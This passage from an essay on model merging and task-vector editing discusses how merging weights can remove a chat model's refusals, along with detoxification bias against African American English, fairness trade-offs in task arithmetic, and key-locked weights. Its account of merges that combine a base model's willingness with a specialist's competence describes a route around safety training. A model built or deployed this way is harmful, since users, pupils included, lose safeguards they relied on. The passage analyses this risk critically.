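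Specialist skills make the problem worse, because a merge can combine one model's tendency to attempt harmful requests with another's technical competence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model attempts every harmful request in some technical field but can usefully answer only 5% of them. A specialist chat model is competent to answer 60% but refuses 90% of requests. If its refusals are unrelated to difficulty, it gives useful answers to 6%. A merge that attempts 80% of the requests and is competent on half of those would give useful answers to 40%.

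A defender of the argument could reply that anyone can make the same merge at home, since the calculation doesn't need a graphics processor. The baseline would then be the most dangerous model that people can easily build from public parts. This version is stronger, but it works only if every part is public. Convenience also matters, because many people who would download a finished model would never make one themselves.

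The argument fails for closed models. If a company has never released its base model, the public has no access to that model's outputs. Outsiders can't merge the weights, as Hu and colleagues note, but the company can. If it moves its chat model towards the private base and offers the result to customers, it may expose them to behaviour that was not available before.

The argument also leaves out people who aren't trying to misuse anything. A school might choose a chat model because it reliably refuses to produce abuse. If the supplier replaces it with a merge that is better calibrated but less safe, pupils will see more abuse, and the fact that a worse model was already available online doesn't help them. For these users, the merge should be compared with the model they would otherwise have had.

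The public release of a base model can therefore help justify publishing a clearly labelled merge for research, but not quietly changing a product. Hu and colleagues urge anyone who uses their method to run thorough safety tests. The supplier should also tell customers which safeguards have become weaker, so they can decide whether to accept the change.

### Whose judgement an edit contains

Someone has to decide what counts as toxic before toxicity can be subtracted from a model. In the GPT-2 experiment, that judgement came from the comments' toxicity scores and an automatic classifier. If the scores reflect some people's views more than others', the edit will too. Its side effects may then affect people who had no part in the decision, which is a reason to give them some say in it.

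*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), which studied earlier detoxification methods, found that toxicity classifiers were more likely to flag tweets in African American English. Detoxification lowered the automatic scores for prompts in both this dialect and White-aligned English, but the scores for African American English remained substantially higher. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity in the two, so the classifier exaggerated the difference.

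*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that detoxified models were worse at producing and understanding African American English. Its speakers might have to change how they write to get good service. The models also tended to avoid mentioning minority groups. The paper compares this with Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

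Both papers predate task vectors, so they don't give direct evidence about subtraction. But a vector made from comments that people or classifiers have rated unfairly could cause the same harm. The Wikipedia articles used as a control for GPT-2 contain little informal dialect, so that test would probably have missed the problem.

Graßhoff and colleagues cite studies in which unlearning disproportionately harmed some subgroups. Deleting one person's data could therefore make the model work less well for other people. They note that this may conflict with the GDPR's principles of fairness and accuracy.

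Leaving a model unedited is arguably also a choice. An unedited model reflects the judgements of whoever selected its training data, and the people its outputs insult had no say in those judgements either. That is a good reason not to treat it as neutral, but an editor is still responsible for checking who is worse off after the edit, because protecting one group doesn't justify harming another unnecessarily.

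### Evidence on adding vectors for different groups

Task vectors can sometimes reduce unequal treatment. In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B to detect hate speech in comments labelled by gender or racial group. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each group's comments and added the resulting vectors. This improved fairness for five of seven gender groups and three of eight racial groups, compared with fine-tuning one model on all the comments.

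The study used two measures of fairness. Demographic parity difference is the gap between groups in the share of comments the model flags. Equalised odds difference is the gap between groups in how often the model catches hateful comments and how often it wrongly flags harmless ones.

Equalised odds and demographic parity can conflict. Suppose that 50 of 100 comments in one group are hateful, and 20 of 100 in another. A perfect detector flags 50% of the first group and 20% of the second, so its equalised odds difference is zero but its demographic parity difference is 30 percentage points. To flag both groups equally often, it would have to make mistakes. An editor who chooses which measure to optimise is therefore making a value judgement.

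Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues then added a single group's vector to the model they had fine-tuned on all the comments. The vector for men reduced the average disparities between gender groups, but accuracy for women was consistently lower. The vector for women improved accuracy for trans women, but the fairness measures for men tended to get worse as the vector's strength increased. Adding the vector for Native Americans left overall accuracy stable but increased the disparities between racial groups.

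Reporting only the averages would have hidden some of these losses. Results for the smallest groups are less certain, since the data contained 2,057 comments labelled for women but only 114 for non-binary people. The study covers addition in models that classify comments or photographs, so subtracting toxicity from a chat model could have different effects.

The editor of a public model cannot get consent from everyone an edit might affect, but can publish the examples that defined the trait, ask speakers of the relevant dialects to help rate them, and report the results for each group separately. If one group bears most of the harm, the editor should ask its members for their views before releasing the model, or use a weaker edit.

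### Open access and control over editing

Some proposals for preventing misuse would change who gets to decide which capabilities are added or removed. Youssef and colleagues suggest training models so that any edit ruins them unless the editor has a private key. The model's creator could keep the key or share it with trusted developers.

A working lock of this kind would stop many attackers. Unless the keyholder agreed, it would also stop researchers from measuring the side effects of subtraction and communities from improving how a model handles their own language. Companies would have more power over which values their models express and which independent tests take place. Youssef and colleagues themselves note that developers publish weights partly so that others can reproduce and extend their work. The case for a lock is strongest for models with very dangerous capabilities, where the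 harm from a single edit could outweigh these losses.

They also propose two measures that leave people free to edit. One is to verify that an uploaded model results from the training its uploader describes. The other is a voluntary "Edit Declaration Badge" that gives uploaders more prominent placement on the hub if they disclose their methods and changes. An attacker could lie about the changes, so the badge would need some verification. Even without verification, it would be useful against honest omissions.
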